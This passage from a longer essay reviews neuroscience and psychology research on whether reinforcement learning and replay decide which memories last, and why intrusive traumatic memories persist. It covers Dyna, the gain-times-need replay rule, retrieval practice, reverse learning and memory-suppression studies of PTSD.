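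A rule seems to have become an end in itself if a person still defends it after it has stopped bringing those benefits and begun to do harm. Ainslie notes that people with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder often defend their rigid habits, while people troubled by short-lived compulsive urges are usually eager to be rid of them. But people who defend a harmful rule may fear that abandoning it would destroy their confidence in all their other rules, in which case they are still protecting it for the sake of something else. To tell these explanations apart, a therapist would have to convince the person that their other rules were safe and see whether they then let this one go.

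## Does the brain strengthen memories by reinforcement learning?

Most memories last or fade without anyone choosing, unlike personal rules, which people choose to defend. A woman may remember the smell of her first classroom for sixty years and forget Tuesday's lunch by Friday. Some neuroscientists think the brain selects memories by reinforcement learning, strengthening those that are most useful for getting reward. Memories may also grow stronger because they come to mind, and stronger memories come to mind more often. This loop looks more like a memory working for its own survival than selection by reward does, although the models that describe the loop don't include any aims.

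### Consolidation and replay

Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker found in 1900 that people remembered less of a list of nonsense syllables if they studied a second list soon afterwards. They inferred that some process continues after learning has stopped and gradually makes the memory last. Psychologists call this consolidation. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it at two levels. Synaptic consolidation stabilises changes in the connections between neurons, while systems consolidation reorganises a memory across brain regions over a longer time.

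In the standard theory of systems consolidation, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new memory quickly and the cortex learns it slowly. The hippocampus repeatedly reactivates the parts of the cortex that took part in the experience, until the connections among them can support the memory without the hippocampus. If this is right, damage to the hippocampus should spare old memories. But *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* (Lee and Jung, 2025) cites studies in which people and animals with such damage lost old memories of events as well as recent ones.

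In two other theories, the hippocampus stays involved in memory for life. According to multiple trace theory, each recall of an event lays down another trace in the hippocampus, which makes the event easier to recall again. According to trace transformation theory, the hippocampus and cortex hold different versions of a memory, which continue to interact and change.

All these theories require something to reactivate the memory, and the leading candidate is replay. Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. When it later rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire in the same order, but much faster. Most replay happens during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of synchronised activity. Some sequences run backwards, and others join parts of different routes into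 a path the rat has never taken.

Replay seems to help cause lasting memory. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which disrupting replay impaired later spatial memory. In other experiments, researchers paired sounds or smells with pictures or the locations of objects, then presented the same sounds or smells during sleep. This improved later recall of the paired pictures or locations.

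None of this explains why only a few experiences last. Emotion partly explains it, because stress hormones such as adrenaline and cortisol strengthen memories through their effects on the amygdala. But Lee and Jung point out that drugs acting on these hormones can improve an animal's memory even when given hours after training. Such a broad signal could mark a whole afternoon as important, but it is unclear how it would pick out the sights and sounds that mattered. Reinforcement learning offers a more selective criterion for which memories to strengthen.

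### Learning from simulated experience

A simple reward learner wastes most of its experience. Suppose a rat makes five moves along a corridor and finds food worth 1 at the end. Assume that each update corrects the whole prediction error and that a reward loses a tenth of its value for each move of delay. After the first run, only the last move has gained value. On the second run, the fourth move leads to a situation already worth 1, so its value rises to 0.9. The first move gains value only on the fifth run.

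Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm, introduced in 1991, avoids most of this repetition. It learns from each real move in the usual way, but it also builds a model of the world that records where each move led and what reward followed. Between real moves, it uses the model to simulate moves and updates their values as if they were real. If it simulates the corridor backwards after the first run, the values of the earlier moves become 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 before the rat takes another step.

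The original Dyna program chose simulated moves at random, which is inefficient when there are many to choose from. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw worked out in 2018 which memory a learner should replay first if it wants as much future reward as possible:

priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal would collect on each future visit to a place because the replay had changed its choice there. Need is how many times it can expect to visit that place, with later visits counting for less.

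Suppose a rat believes the left arm of a maze is worth 5 and the right arm 3, so it always goes left. If replaying a recent disappointment lowers the value of left to 1, the rat will switch to the right arm and get 3 instead of 1 on each visit, a gain of 2. But if the rat seldom returns to this maze, need might be 0.1, which gives a priority of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Another memory might improve a choice by only 0.5, but at a junction on the rat's usual route, where need is 0.6. That memory has a priority of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the rat should replay it first.

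Gain is multiplied by need because the benefit of an update adds up over time. *Exploring replay* (2025) explains that an update matters only if it changes the animal's policy. If the policy changes at one junction, the benefit at each future moment is the gain multiplied by the discounted chance of being at that junction, and the total benefit is the sum over all those moments. The gain is the same each time, so it can be taken outside the sum, and the remaining sum is need.

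The rule explains several findings about replay. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the moves that led to it, so replay should run backwards from the reward. Before a run, need is highest for the places ahead, so replay should run forwards. When Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki recorded from rats on a track in 2007, 841 of 887 forward replays came before a run and 395 of 464 reverse replays came after one. Replaying a bad outcome can also have high priority if it changes what the animal does. In a 2017 experiment, rats replayed the path to a place where they had received a shock, and then avoided that place.

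This scheme prioritises memories for replay by how useful they are to the animal. Replaying a memory also lowers its later priority. Once the value of the left arm has fallen to 1, replaying the disappointment again changes nothing, so its gain is 0. A brain that followed the rule perfectly would stop replaying a memory once doing so had no further effect on behaviour.

The rule describes what an ideal learner would do, but not how a brain could do it. To rank its memories, the brain would apparently have to know in advance how much each replay would help. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, consider this implausible. But a simpler process might approximate the rule. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) selects replays based on the animal's experience and the layout of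 its surroundings, without calculating how much any replay would help. Early in learning, it often produces the same sequences as Mattar and Daw's rule, and it helps a simulated animal learn almost as well.

### A generator and a selector

Lee and Jung suggest how the hippocampus might carry out something like Dyna. In their model, area CA3 generates many sequences of activity, some from experience and some new, regardless of their value. Area CA1 receives these sequences and reinforces the ones associated with high value. A rat that has found food at the end of one path could therefore strengthen the sequences for both the route it took and a shortcut it has never tried.

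The anatomy of CA3 suits it to generating sequences. In rats, each of its main neurons receives about 12,000 connections from other CA3 neurons, which make up three quarters of its excitatory input. Activity in a few neurons can therefore spread to many others, especially during rest and deep sleep, when inhibition is low. Most of the connections are weak, which lets the sequences vary. A connection grows stronger when its two neurons fire within about 150 milliseconds of each other in either order, so neurons that represent neighbouring places become linked whichever way the rat was travelling.

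CA1 has few internal connections of this kind, but its value signals are much stronger than CA3's. In rats, they are comparable to those in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions long known for such signals. They also overlap in time with signals about the rat's choice and its reward, so CA1 has the information it would need to calculate a prediction error. *Remembering rewarding futures* (2018), which introduced the model, adds that CA1 neurons representing places near a reward fire together during ripples more than those representing places farther away. Reward also increases reactivation in CA3, but no more for neurons representing places near the reward than for others.

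Researchers have also inactivated the two areas separately. Inactivating CA1 impaired animals' ability to learn values, but not their ability to use values to choose. Inactivating CA3 did not impair value learning. This is good evidence that CA1 helps animals learn what things are worth, but it does not show that CA1 determines which memories will last.

The comparison with Dyna obscures a similar difference. In Dyna, a simulated move changes a value, but the program keeps its record of the move whether the value is high or low. In Lee and Jung's model, CA1 also strengthens the sequence itself. Their description of consolidation as offline reinforcement learning therefore combines two claims that could each be true without the other: that replay teaches an animal which actions are valuable, and that value determines which memories last.

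The model makes predictions that researchers have yet to test. Replay should depend on value more in CA1 than in CA3, and blocking changes in the connections from CA3 to CA1 while a rat explores should make CA1 replay less dependent on value. Such experiments will be difficult to interpret because CA1 receives its sequences from CA3, so a change in one area affects the other. Lee and Jung also do not settle how the hippocampus handles negative values, which matters because people remember many events they would rather have avoided.

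### Does replay favour reward?

Larger rewards often bring more replay. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (2018) describes an experiment by Ellen Ambrose and colleagues in which the number of reverse replays rose with reward size, but the number of forward replays did not. *Long-Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025) reports that rats' replays during sleep were also biased toward larger rewards. Frédéric Michon and colleagues found in 2019 that large rewards improved rats' memory in harder versions of a spatial task, and that disrupting ripples interfered with this benefit. Their experiment comes closest to showing that reward strengthens memories through replay.

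Matthias Gruber and colleagues (2016) found similar evidence in people. They scanned volunteers resting after learning, and found that the hippocampus preferentially reactivated patterns from high-reward contexts. This reactivation predicted what the volunteers later remembered, but that is a correlation, and a more vivid first impression could have caused both. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) found that replay during rest was related to people's ability to revise their plans. This supports the claim that replay teaches values more than it supports the claim that value preserves memories.

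In most of these experiments, a large reward was also a surprising one. Roscow and colleagues designed a maze to separate reward size from surprise. For the first 15 sessions, its three arms delivered sugar water on 75%, 50% and 25% of valid visits, and a rat could get a reward only if it changed arms after each visit. Once a rat knows these odds, a reward worth 1 produces a prediction error of 0.25 in the best arm and 0.75 in the worst, so the same drink is three times as surprising in the worst arm.

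The researchers then tried to predict the choices of six rats over 22 daily sessions, using a reward-learning model that could replay past trials between sessions. The model's predictions improved when replay favoured trials with large prediction errors, but not when it chose trials at random or favoured those with high expected reward. In three other rats, the researchers recorded from CA1 and the ventral striatum. The pairs of striatal neurons that reactivated most strongly during rest had fired after rewards that were less expected. Among pairs with one neuron in each region, those that reactivated most strongly had instead fired as the rat approached an arm where it expected a reward.

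The behavioural result favours surprise over reward, but the recordings contain signals of both error and expectation. The sample was also small, at nine rats, and a model can predict choices well without matching what happens in the brain between sessions. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that replay helps animals learn values. It is weaker evidence about retention, because Roscow and colleagues measured the rats' choices, not how long they remembered each trial.

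Other results are harder to reconcile with reward-driven replay. Alyssa Carey and colleagues (2019) let four rats choose between food in one arm of a maze and water in the other. The rats mostly chose food on days when they were hungry and water on days when they were thirsty. Their replay shifted the other way, toward the water arm when they were hungry and the food arm when they were thirsty. The shift was already present before the rats ran each day, and a session of running did not reverse it. If replay simply favoured the outcome the animal currently valued most, it should have shifted toward the arm the rats preferred that day.

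In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues trained four rats to find which of eight arms held a large reward. The reward stayed in place for between 4 and 15 successful visits and then moved without warning. Before the rats chose an arm, they replayed the previous goal about twice as often as would otherwise be expected. They kept doing this while they found and used two further goals, although they had stopped favouring the old arm within a few trials. Replaying an arm did not change how likely the rats were to choose it next. They also tended to replay arms they had not visited recently, so Gillespie's team concluded that replay mainly protects memories that might otherwise fade.

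Reward still affected replay in that experiment. The more often a rat had found the reward in an arm, the more it replayed that arm. The results contradict the idea that replay follows current value or directs the next choice. However, the rats knew the task well, and replay may guide choices more while an animal is still learning. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) reanalysed recordings from another navigation task and found that rats' replays resembled the simulated journeys of a program that plans ahead.

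Human brains may use replay both to plan and to preserve memories, at different times. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they instead replayed paths they had visited less often recently. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (2026) presents the compatible view that replay may help prevent forgetting and improve future behaviour without determining the next choice.

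Zhou and colleagues can explain many of these findings without assuming that the brain calculates value. In their model, the brain links each experience to a context, a fading mixture of whatever came just before. Reactivating one experience brings back its context, which tends to reactivate the experiences just before and after it. Reward only makes the brain form these links faster at the time of the event. With a single set of parameters, the model reproduces reverse replay after reward, extra replay of rewarded places, replay of sequences the animal has never experienced, and the bias away from recent paths.

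If this account is correct, reward affects which memories last by making some of them stronger from the start. That would still be selection by reinforcement in a loose sense, but no process would evaluate memories during sleep and keep the useful ones. The model seems a better guide to which memories are replayed than the gain-times-need rule, since it doesn't require knowing each replay's benefits in advance. However, Zhou's team tried to reproduce only the general pattern of each finding, not its exact size.

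### Dopamine and retention

If dopamine, the brain's usual reward signal, selected memories, interfering with it should change which ones replay or last. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, Kleinman and Foster (2025) used a drug to silence dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, in four rats. Three control rats received the same drug but lacked the receptor it needed to work. The rats ran back and forth between two drops of liquid chocolate, and partway through the session the drop at one end became four times as large.

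Ripples became more frequent at the end with the larger reward even when the dopamine neurons were silent. On new tracks, they also became more frequent at the other end, where the reward had not changed. This did not happen on familiar tracks, where the rate of ripples still followed prediction error. So reward can increase replay without this source of dopamine, although in a new place the dopamine helps limit the increase to the end where the reward grew. Some other signal must carry information about reward to the hippocampus.

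People with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine neurons and take drugs that partly make up for the loss, so researchers can compare the same person with and without medication. Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease*, taught 18 patients to choose between symbols that led to a smiling face with different probabilities. They tested the patients' memory after 30 minutes and again after 24 hours. Each patient did this four times, once for each combination of being on or off medication on the first and second days.

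Medication made no difference to how well the patients learned. But among those who took the second day's test off medication, patients retained more over 24 hours if they had been medicated while learning (p = 0.011). First-day medication had no significant effect when all four conditions were analyzed together (p = 0.114), or when patients took the second test on medication. All the patients resumed their drugs straight after the first session, so any benefit must have arisen during learning or in roughly the next hour and a half.

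A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that the effect on retention was really an effect on recall. In *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults*, Grogan, Isotalus and colleagues (2019) gave 31 healthy older people either levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, or a placebo an hour before testing them on values they had learned the previous day. The drug did not change their accuracy, and a Bayesian analysis found the data about 3.6 times as likely if the drug had no effect as if it had one. Together, the two studies hint that dopamine around the time of learning helps memories survive. They cannot show that it helps rewarding memories in particular, because medication raises dopamine throughout a session and not just after particular events.

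### Memories that grow stronger through use

Recalling something makes it easier to recall later. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke showed this in 2006 with students who learned a short prose passage. One group read it in four study periods. Another read it in one period and then spent three periods writing down everything they could remember, without being told what they had missed. Five minutes later, the first group remembered more (83% against 71%). A week later, the group that had practised recall remembered 61% and the group that had only read remembered 40%.

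Psychologists call this retrieval practice. No prize followed the recall, but remembering may be satisfying in itself, so the experiment does not completely exclude reward. The result resembles the account of habits in which repetition alone strengthens a response. Retrieval practice can also make other memories harder to recall. In 1994, Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people practise recalling some members of a category, such as "orange" for fruit. People then recalled the other fruits less well than words from categories they had not practised at all.

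In these experiments, the researchers decided what people would recall, but a memory's strength may also influence how often it returns. Fauth and van Rossum (2019), in *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover*, studied how memories last when the brain constantly removes synapses and grows new ones. They simulated a network in which each memory was a group of strongly connected neurons. During simulated rest, chance activity in part of a group spread to the other neurons in it. This joint firing strengthened the connections within the group, which made up for the synapses it had lost. Brief reactivation each day was enough to preserve the memories and even strengthen them.

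Old memories in animals may need similar upkeep. *Comparing Theories for the Maintenance of Late LTP and Long-Term Memory* (2020) cites experiments in which researchers waited several months after training, then reduced a receptor that synapses need for strengthening. This impaired old memories of fear and taste. We would expect this if reactivation has to renew a memory periodically, but the receptor might also support a chemical process that maintains synapses without replay.

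Such a loop can make unequal memories more unequal. Suppose memory A has a strength of 2, memory B has a strength of 1, and each reactivation adds 1 to the reactivated memory's strength. If the chance of reactivation is proportional to strength, A is reactivated two thirds of the time, and its share of the total strength stays at two thirds on average. If the chance is proportional to the *square* of strength, A is reactivated four times out of five. Its average share after one reactivation is then 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 2/4 = 0.70, and it tends to keep growing. Zhou and colleagues describe this rich-get-richer problem as common in models that learn from their own replay.

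### What stops the strongest memories from taking over

Modellers usually solve the problem by adding a mechanism that limits the replay of well-learned memories. In Zhou's model, the more often an animal repeats an experience, the less likely replay is to start from it, which leaves room for weaker memories. An experience also cannot appear twice in the same burst of replay. The researchers predict that the brain must have such a mechanism, because otherwise the best-learned memories would crowd out the others. They cite evidence that some inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus become more active with experience, but nobody has identified the mechanism itself.

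Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed a more drastic brake in 1983. They argued that a network storing many overlapping memories will also develop "parasitic" patterns, such as mixtures of several memories, that arise too easily and then persist. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams, waves of activity from the brainstem stimulate the cortex more or less at random. Crick and Mitchison suggested that the brain weakens whatever patterns result, a process they called reverse learning. They thought that trying to remember dreams might be unwise, because it could preserve patterns better forgotten.

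John Hopfield and colleagues showed in the same year that the idea works in a simple network. Each neuron i has a state xᵢ of +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network adds the product xᵢxⱼ to the connection between each pair of neurons. To unlearn, it starts from a random state, settles into whatever pattern is easiest to reach, and changes each connection in the opposite direction:

wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ − εxᵢxⱼ

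Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Patterns that are too easy to reach come up most often, so they lose the most strength. A moderate amount of this weakening removed many of the false patterns and made the real memories more equally accessible. In Fauth and van Rossum's network, by contrast, a pattern gets stronger each time it returns spontaneously.

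The evidence from sleep does not clearly favour consolidation or reverse learning. Chen and colleagues report that REM sleep involves both pruning and strengthening of connections, and that depriving animals of it just after training can abolish their improvement on a task. Either process could explain this loss, because clearing away interference should also improve performance. In 2019, Shuntaro Izawa and colleagues silenced a group of hypothalamic neurons in mice during REM sleep, and the mice remembered more. Those neurons therefore seem to promote forgetting, but the experiment did not show that they target patterns that return too easily.

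### Does the memory do any of the selecting?

A memory's existing strength has its most direct role in a theory from Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024), in *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*. Their model has a short-term and a long-term store. When an event occurs, the model measures how well the changes it would make to the short-term store match what that store already contains:

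r = w · w*

In this formula, w is the current set of connection strengths in the short-term store, w* is the pattern of changes needed to store the event, and r is the overlap between them. The long-term store learns from the event only if r reaches a threshold. A first encounter usually produces little overlap, so it leaves a trace only in the short-term store. If the event happens again before that trace fades, the overlap is larger and the long-term store can learn it too.

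This filters out coincidences. Suppose a quarter of events belong to one reliable pattern and the rest are accidents. If 60% of the reliable events pass the threshold but only 2% of the accidents do, the reliable pattern makes up 0.15/(0.15 + 0.015), or about 91%, of what reaches the long-term store. Fruit flies seem to work in a similar way. They form a long-term memory linking a smell to an outcome only after the two occur together repeatedly. In songbirds, the quality of the performance affects how quickly a song passes into the pathway that supports it long-term.

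Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar use "reinforcement" to mean repeated encounters, not reward. They include reward only when they apply the model to learning which actions lead to it. The overlap then depends on the reward multiplied by the learner's confidence in its choice, so the long-term store learns most when a confident choice succeeds. Roscow found almost the opposite, since success is not surprising when the learner is confident. Both could be true if surprise determines what the brain practises soon after learning and reliability determines what it keeps for years.

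An existing trace therefore takes part in selection here, because it helps the next copy of the same memory to last. But it does not affect whether the event happens again, and it would help a rumour heard twice to last equally well whether it was true or false. The model also works for any recurring pattern, so a trace would help a similar memory as much as its own.

Self-strengthening memories meet the influence test, as a spreading fire does. They may also be harmful, as Crick and Mitchison's parasitic patterns would be. They do worse on the signal test, because no memory in any of these theories has its own reward. The value signals in CA1 and the prediction errors in Roscow's model concern rewards to the whole animal.

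The route test is whether a memory would find another way to stay strong if its usual way were blocked. Igor Gridchyn and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test in 2020. They taught rats where to find food in two different environments, then monitored the hippocampus while the rats slept and interrupted replay whenever it represented one of the two. Afterwards, the rats had trouble finding the food in that environment but not in the other. The researchers were not looking for attempts to get around the interruption, but the poorer memory is what we would expect if replay had been strengthening a pattern that could not find another way to stay strong.

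## Why do intrusive memories keep returning?

Months after a car crash, a driver may suddenly see the oncoming headlights again while washing the dishes. An intrusive memory is an unwanted memory that repeatedly comes to mind involuntarily. Such memories look more like sub-agents than ordinary memories do, because they return even when the person tries to keep them out. If each return strengthened them, as in the self-reinforcing networks described above, they should become more frequent over time. Most fade instead, so we need to explain why only some persist.

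### What intrusive memories are like

Brewin, Gregory and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusive Images in Psychological Disorders*, reviewed interviews with patients with a wide range of diagnoses. Patients typically reported one to three recurring intrusions, and rarely more than six. Most were vivid images that came with strong emotions and bodily sensations, and their content matched the disorder. People with social phobia, for instance, saw themselves being humiliated. Some images were not literal memories. One woman kept seeing herself lurching about and making meaningless noises, which she linked to a day in the school playground when other children mocked her for pretending to be a horse. Patients in that study had often not noticed such a link before the interview.

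People without a disorder also have intrusive memories, but fewer and less distressing ones. Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, cites a study in which 71% of elderly people ruminated unpleasantly about past traumatic events.

Intrusive memories are best known as a symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a terrible event and avoid reminders of it. How often a memory returns is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Tanja Michael, Anke Ehlers and colleagues found in 2005 that trauma survivors with and without PTSD differed only slightly in how many intrusive memories they had. Those with PTSD found the memories more distressing and felt more strongly that the event was happening again. These qualities also predicted how severe their symptoms would be six months later.

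For most people, memories of distressing events become less intrusive with time, as Catarino, Küpper and colleagues (2015) note in *Failing to Forget*. The improvement can be slow. In a survey of trauma survivors in Detroit, a quarter of those with PTSD symptoms in the first weeks had recovered six months later, but 70% still had the disorder after a year. Symptoms can also build up gradually. In Brewin's review, about 15% of civilian PTSD cases and 38% of combat-related cases began at least six months after the event.

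Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed at least five explanations for the intrusions that persist, and each implies a different remedy:

| Explanation | Why the memory returns | What should make it return less |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual encoding | Extreme stress leaves a vivid sensory record with little information about time and place | Attending to the memory for long enough to connect it with its context |
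| Conditioning | Sights and sounds that accompanied the event now trigger fear | Meeting those triggers repeatedly without coming to harm |
| Weak control | The brain fails to stop recall after a reminder has started it | Stronger inhibition of recall |
| Replay | The brain keeps simulating a rare disaster because avoiding it would be worth so much | Learning what to do, so that more simulation changes nothing |
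| Rewarded attention | Attending to the memory brings an extremely brief reward | A more rewarding use of attention at that moment |

### Sensory records and conditioned cues

According to Chris Brewin's dual representation theory, the brain records an emotional event in two ways. A sensory record preserves the sights, sounds and bodily feelings from the person's own viewpoint. A contextual record, which depends on the hippocampus, places the event in time and space and connects it with the rest of the person's life. Normally the two are linked, so a driver who remembers a crash and pictures the headlights also knows that it happened last March.

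Extreme stress narrows attention and impairs the hippocampus, but makes the amygdala more responsive. It can therefore leave a strong sensory record of an event but a weak record of its context. After a car crash, for example, a reminder may bring back the sight of the headlights without the date, so that the crash seems to be happening now. Brewin and colleagues think that attending to such a flashback would gradually copy its details into the contextual record, but people find flashbacks too unpleasant to attend to, so the flashbacks persist.

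The theory explains why people can have vivid flashbacks of an event they struggle to describe. It also fits experiments in which the accuracy of people's deliberate recall was unrelated to how often the same material intruded. Other memory researchers, including David Rubin and Dorthe Berntsen, think traumatic memories form in the same way as any others. Brewin's group accepts this for most intrusions in depression, so unusual encoding can at most explain flashbacks.

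The conditioning account needs only one kind of learning. A crash is a very large, unexpected punishment, so a single crash should strongly link whatever came just before it with fear. This predicts that people will mostly relive the warning signs rather than the impact. In a 2004 study by Ann Hackmann and colleagues, only 17% of intrusions matched the worst part of the trauma, and most were of moments that signalled it was about to happen or get worse. But a 2005 study by Emily Holmes and colleagues matched 77% of intrusions to the moments people rated as worst. The two teams used different methods, so the question remains open.

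Conditioning explains the fear more easily than it explains the remembered image. Headlights could make the driver's heart race without bringing back any image of the crash. In a 2009 laboratory study, Merel Kindt and colleagues showed that a drug given around the time of a reminder could weaken people's conditioned fear while leaving their conscious memory of the conditioning intact.

Both accounts can explain why exposure therapy works. Patients repeatedly describe the event in detail and visit places that remind them of it, and their intrusions become less frequent. As Brewin's group points out, this would be puzzling if recall simply made a memory stronger. On the conditioning account, patients learn that the reminders no longer lead to harm, while on Brewin's account, patients supply the context that the memory was missing.

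A mouse experiment reported in *Preventing and treating PTSD-like memory by trauma contextualization* gives some support to the idea that context matters. Researchers gave mice a stress hormone as part of fear conditioning. The mice then showed an abnormal fear of a tone but little fear of the place where they had received the shocks. Playing the tone again in that place restored a normal pattern of fear. This treatment worked in six control mice but failed in seven mice when the researchers silenced part of the hippocampus during the session. Brewin's theory would predict this, but the hippocampus also contributes to ordinary extinction, and mice can't report whether they have flashbacks.

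### Difficulty stopping recall

Some researchers ask why the brain fails to stop a memory when a reminder appears, rather than how it stored the event. They study this with the think/no-think task, which Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced in 2001. Participants learn pairs of items, such as a word and a picture. The researchers then show them the first item of some pairs and ask them either to recall the second or to keep it out of mind. In a later memory test, people usually remember fewer of the suppressed items than of the items they learned but were not asked to recall or suppress.

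Suppression also works with unpleasant material. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, Küpper, Benoit and colleagues (2014) found that suppressing disturbing scenes made people less likely to recall them and made what they did recall less detailed. Catarino and colleagues used similar scenes and found that suppression caused much less forgetting in patients with PTSD than in other trauma survivors. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a recent review, reports that this deficit in forgetting was largest in the patients with the most severe symptoms, and that a study of heavily traumatised refugees reached a similar conclusion.

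The largest programme of this kind followed people caught up in the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. *Resilience after trauma* (2020) compared 102 of them with 73 people who had not been in Paris that night. According to Medical Xpress (2020), 55 of the 102 had PTSD. The researchers used pictures of ordinary objects, so they tested general control over memory rather than control over memories of the attacks. Participants lay in a brain scanner and reported after each trial whether the unwanted picture had come to mind.

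When a picture intruded, people without PTSD reduced activity in the hippocampus and other regions involved in memory, whether or not they had been exposed to the attacks, but people with PTSD did not. These results suggest that the difficulty may lie in a faulty control mechanism rather than in the attempt to suppress memories. Many clinicians had believed that such attempts make a traumatic memory return more often.

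In *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD*, Leone, Postel and colleagues (2022) separated predictive control, which acts in advance according to the expected chance of an intrusion, from reactive control, which acts when an intrusion comes as a surprise. They studied both in the same sample, using a model that estimated how strongly each participant expected an intrusion on each trial and updated the estimate using prediction errors. People with PTSD relied too heavily on predictive control and had weak reactive control, which resembles bracing for a memory all day and then being unable to dismiss it.

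In the first study, poor control might have been a result of PTSD rather than a cause. Leone, Casanave and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity of human resilience mechanisms*, therefore tested people twice, 8–18 months after the attacks and again at 30–42 months. Of the 100 exposed people, 34 had PTSD both times, 19 had recovered by the second test, and 43 never had it. The researchers excluded the other four, who developed it late. The sample also included 72 unexposed people.

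The imbalance between the two kinds of control disappeared in the 19 people who recovered but barely changed in the 34 with chronic PTSD. The change in the recovered group differed significantly from the pattern in the other groups (p = 0.018, one-sided). Improved control also came before a reduction in traumatic memories, which the team assessed by telephone five years after the attacks.

This timing makes it more plausible that better control helps people recover. But nobody assigned people to improve their control, so something else, such as better sleep or therapy, may have improved both control and symptoms. Intrusions of the neutral pictures also fell with practice at similar rates in every group, including people with chronic PTSD, which complicates the theory. The deficit in this follow-up was therefore in how the brain exercised control, not in how well people kept out pictures of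 ordinary objects.

People who have been through trauma do not always have poor control over their memories. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*, Hulbert and Anderson (2018) report two experiments in which college students who had been through more trauma forgot more of what they suppressed than students who had been through little or none. The researchers suggest that practice had made these students better at suppressing memories. But people whose memories overwhelm them may be less likely to reach college, in which case the trauma survivors in the sample would have unusually good control.

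The advice to suppress memories is compatible with Brewin's advice to attend to them if the prefrontal cortex controls recall mainly through the contextual record, as Brewin's group proposes. A patient might have to attend to a memory before being able to dismiss it.

### Replay of rare disasters

On the replay account, intrusions are a by-product of planning. Under the gain-times-need rule from the previous section, a memory of a situation that will almost never recur can still have high priority if a better choice there would be valuable enough. Suppose that replaying the moments before a crash would improve a driver's outcome by 1,000 each time the same situation arose, but the driver can expect to face it only 0.001 times. That memory's priority is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. A memory that would improve an everyday choice by 2, in a situation with a need of 0.3, has a priority of only 2 × 0.3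 = 0.6.

*When planning to survive goes wrong* (Gagne, Dayan and Bishop, 2018) reviews evidence that anxious people simulate future disasters more often and think them more likely. People also differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcomes. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) measures this with conditional value at risk, the average outcome across a fixed share of the worst cases. For example, if there is a 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise nothing happens, the average loss is 1 overall but 20 in the worst 5% of cases. Someone who plans for those cases will treat the danger as twenty times larger than someone who plans for the overall average. The paper finds marked risk aversion in a large minority of healthy volunteers, and suggests that planning against rare threats could help explain rumination.

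Animals replay bad outcomes, as in the shock experiment mentioned earlier. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* adds that half of the track was dark and half was bright, and that the rats received the shocks in the dark half. They replayed the path into the shock zone when they reached the boundary between the halves. In people, *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation* links learning about bad outcomes to the reactivation of particular states in a task.

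*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* reproduces replay into the shock zone without calculating how much each replay would help, so such replay does not show that the brain makes that calculation. The rats had strongly preferred the dark half before the shocks, and in the model their familiarity with it made replay more likely to go there.

A large possible gain explains why replay begins, but it is a weaker explanation of why replay continues for years. Once the driver has decided to avoid the junction, replaying the crash brings no further gain. Gagne and colleagues suggest two reasons why it might continue. The person may have believed so firmly that the world was safe that their beliefs never fully adjust to the event, or the brain may have trouble ending a simulation once it starts. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* (Antonov, Gagne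 and colleagues, 2022) offers a third possibility, that replaying a bad action becomes useful again if the learner tends to forget how bad it was. The paper's model explained why people in an earlier experiment replayed poor choices more than good ones.

These additions are plausible, but they put most of the explanation for chronic intrusions outside the gain-times-need rule. The account also has trouble explaining intrusions about events that nobody could have prevented. If no action would have helped, replay has no gain from the start, yet feelings of helplessness are especially common in the intrusions of people with PTSD. Perhaps the brain keeps searching for an action that would have helped because it hasn't established that there was none. The "what if" questions that trauma survivors often ask themselves would fit this idea.

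### Why pain holds our attention

Ainslie's explanation begins with a puzzle about punishment. Pain holds attention, and painful events are easy to remember. But if pain simply weakened whatever led to it, it would also weaken the act of noticing it, and people would learn to ignore burns and forget accidents. Thorndike came across the problem in 1935, when he wrote that thinking of repeating a punished act tends to bring back the memory of the punishment.

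O. H. Mowrer proposed the standard solution in 1947. In his two-factor theory, conditioning makes a person feel fear involuntarily, and relief then rewards whatever lets them escape it. Ainslie rejects the first part. He thinks attention and emotion compete for expression in the same way as voluntary acts, so attending to pain must be rewarding, in his broad sense of the word.

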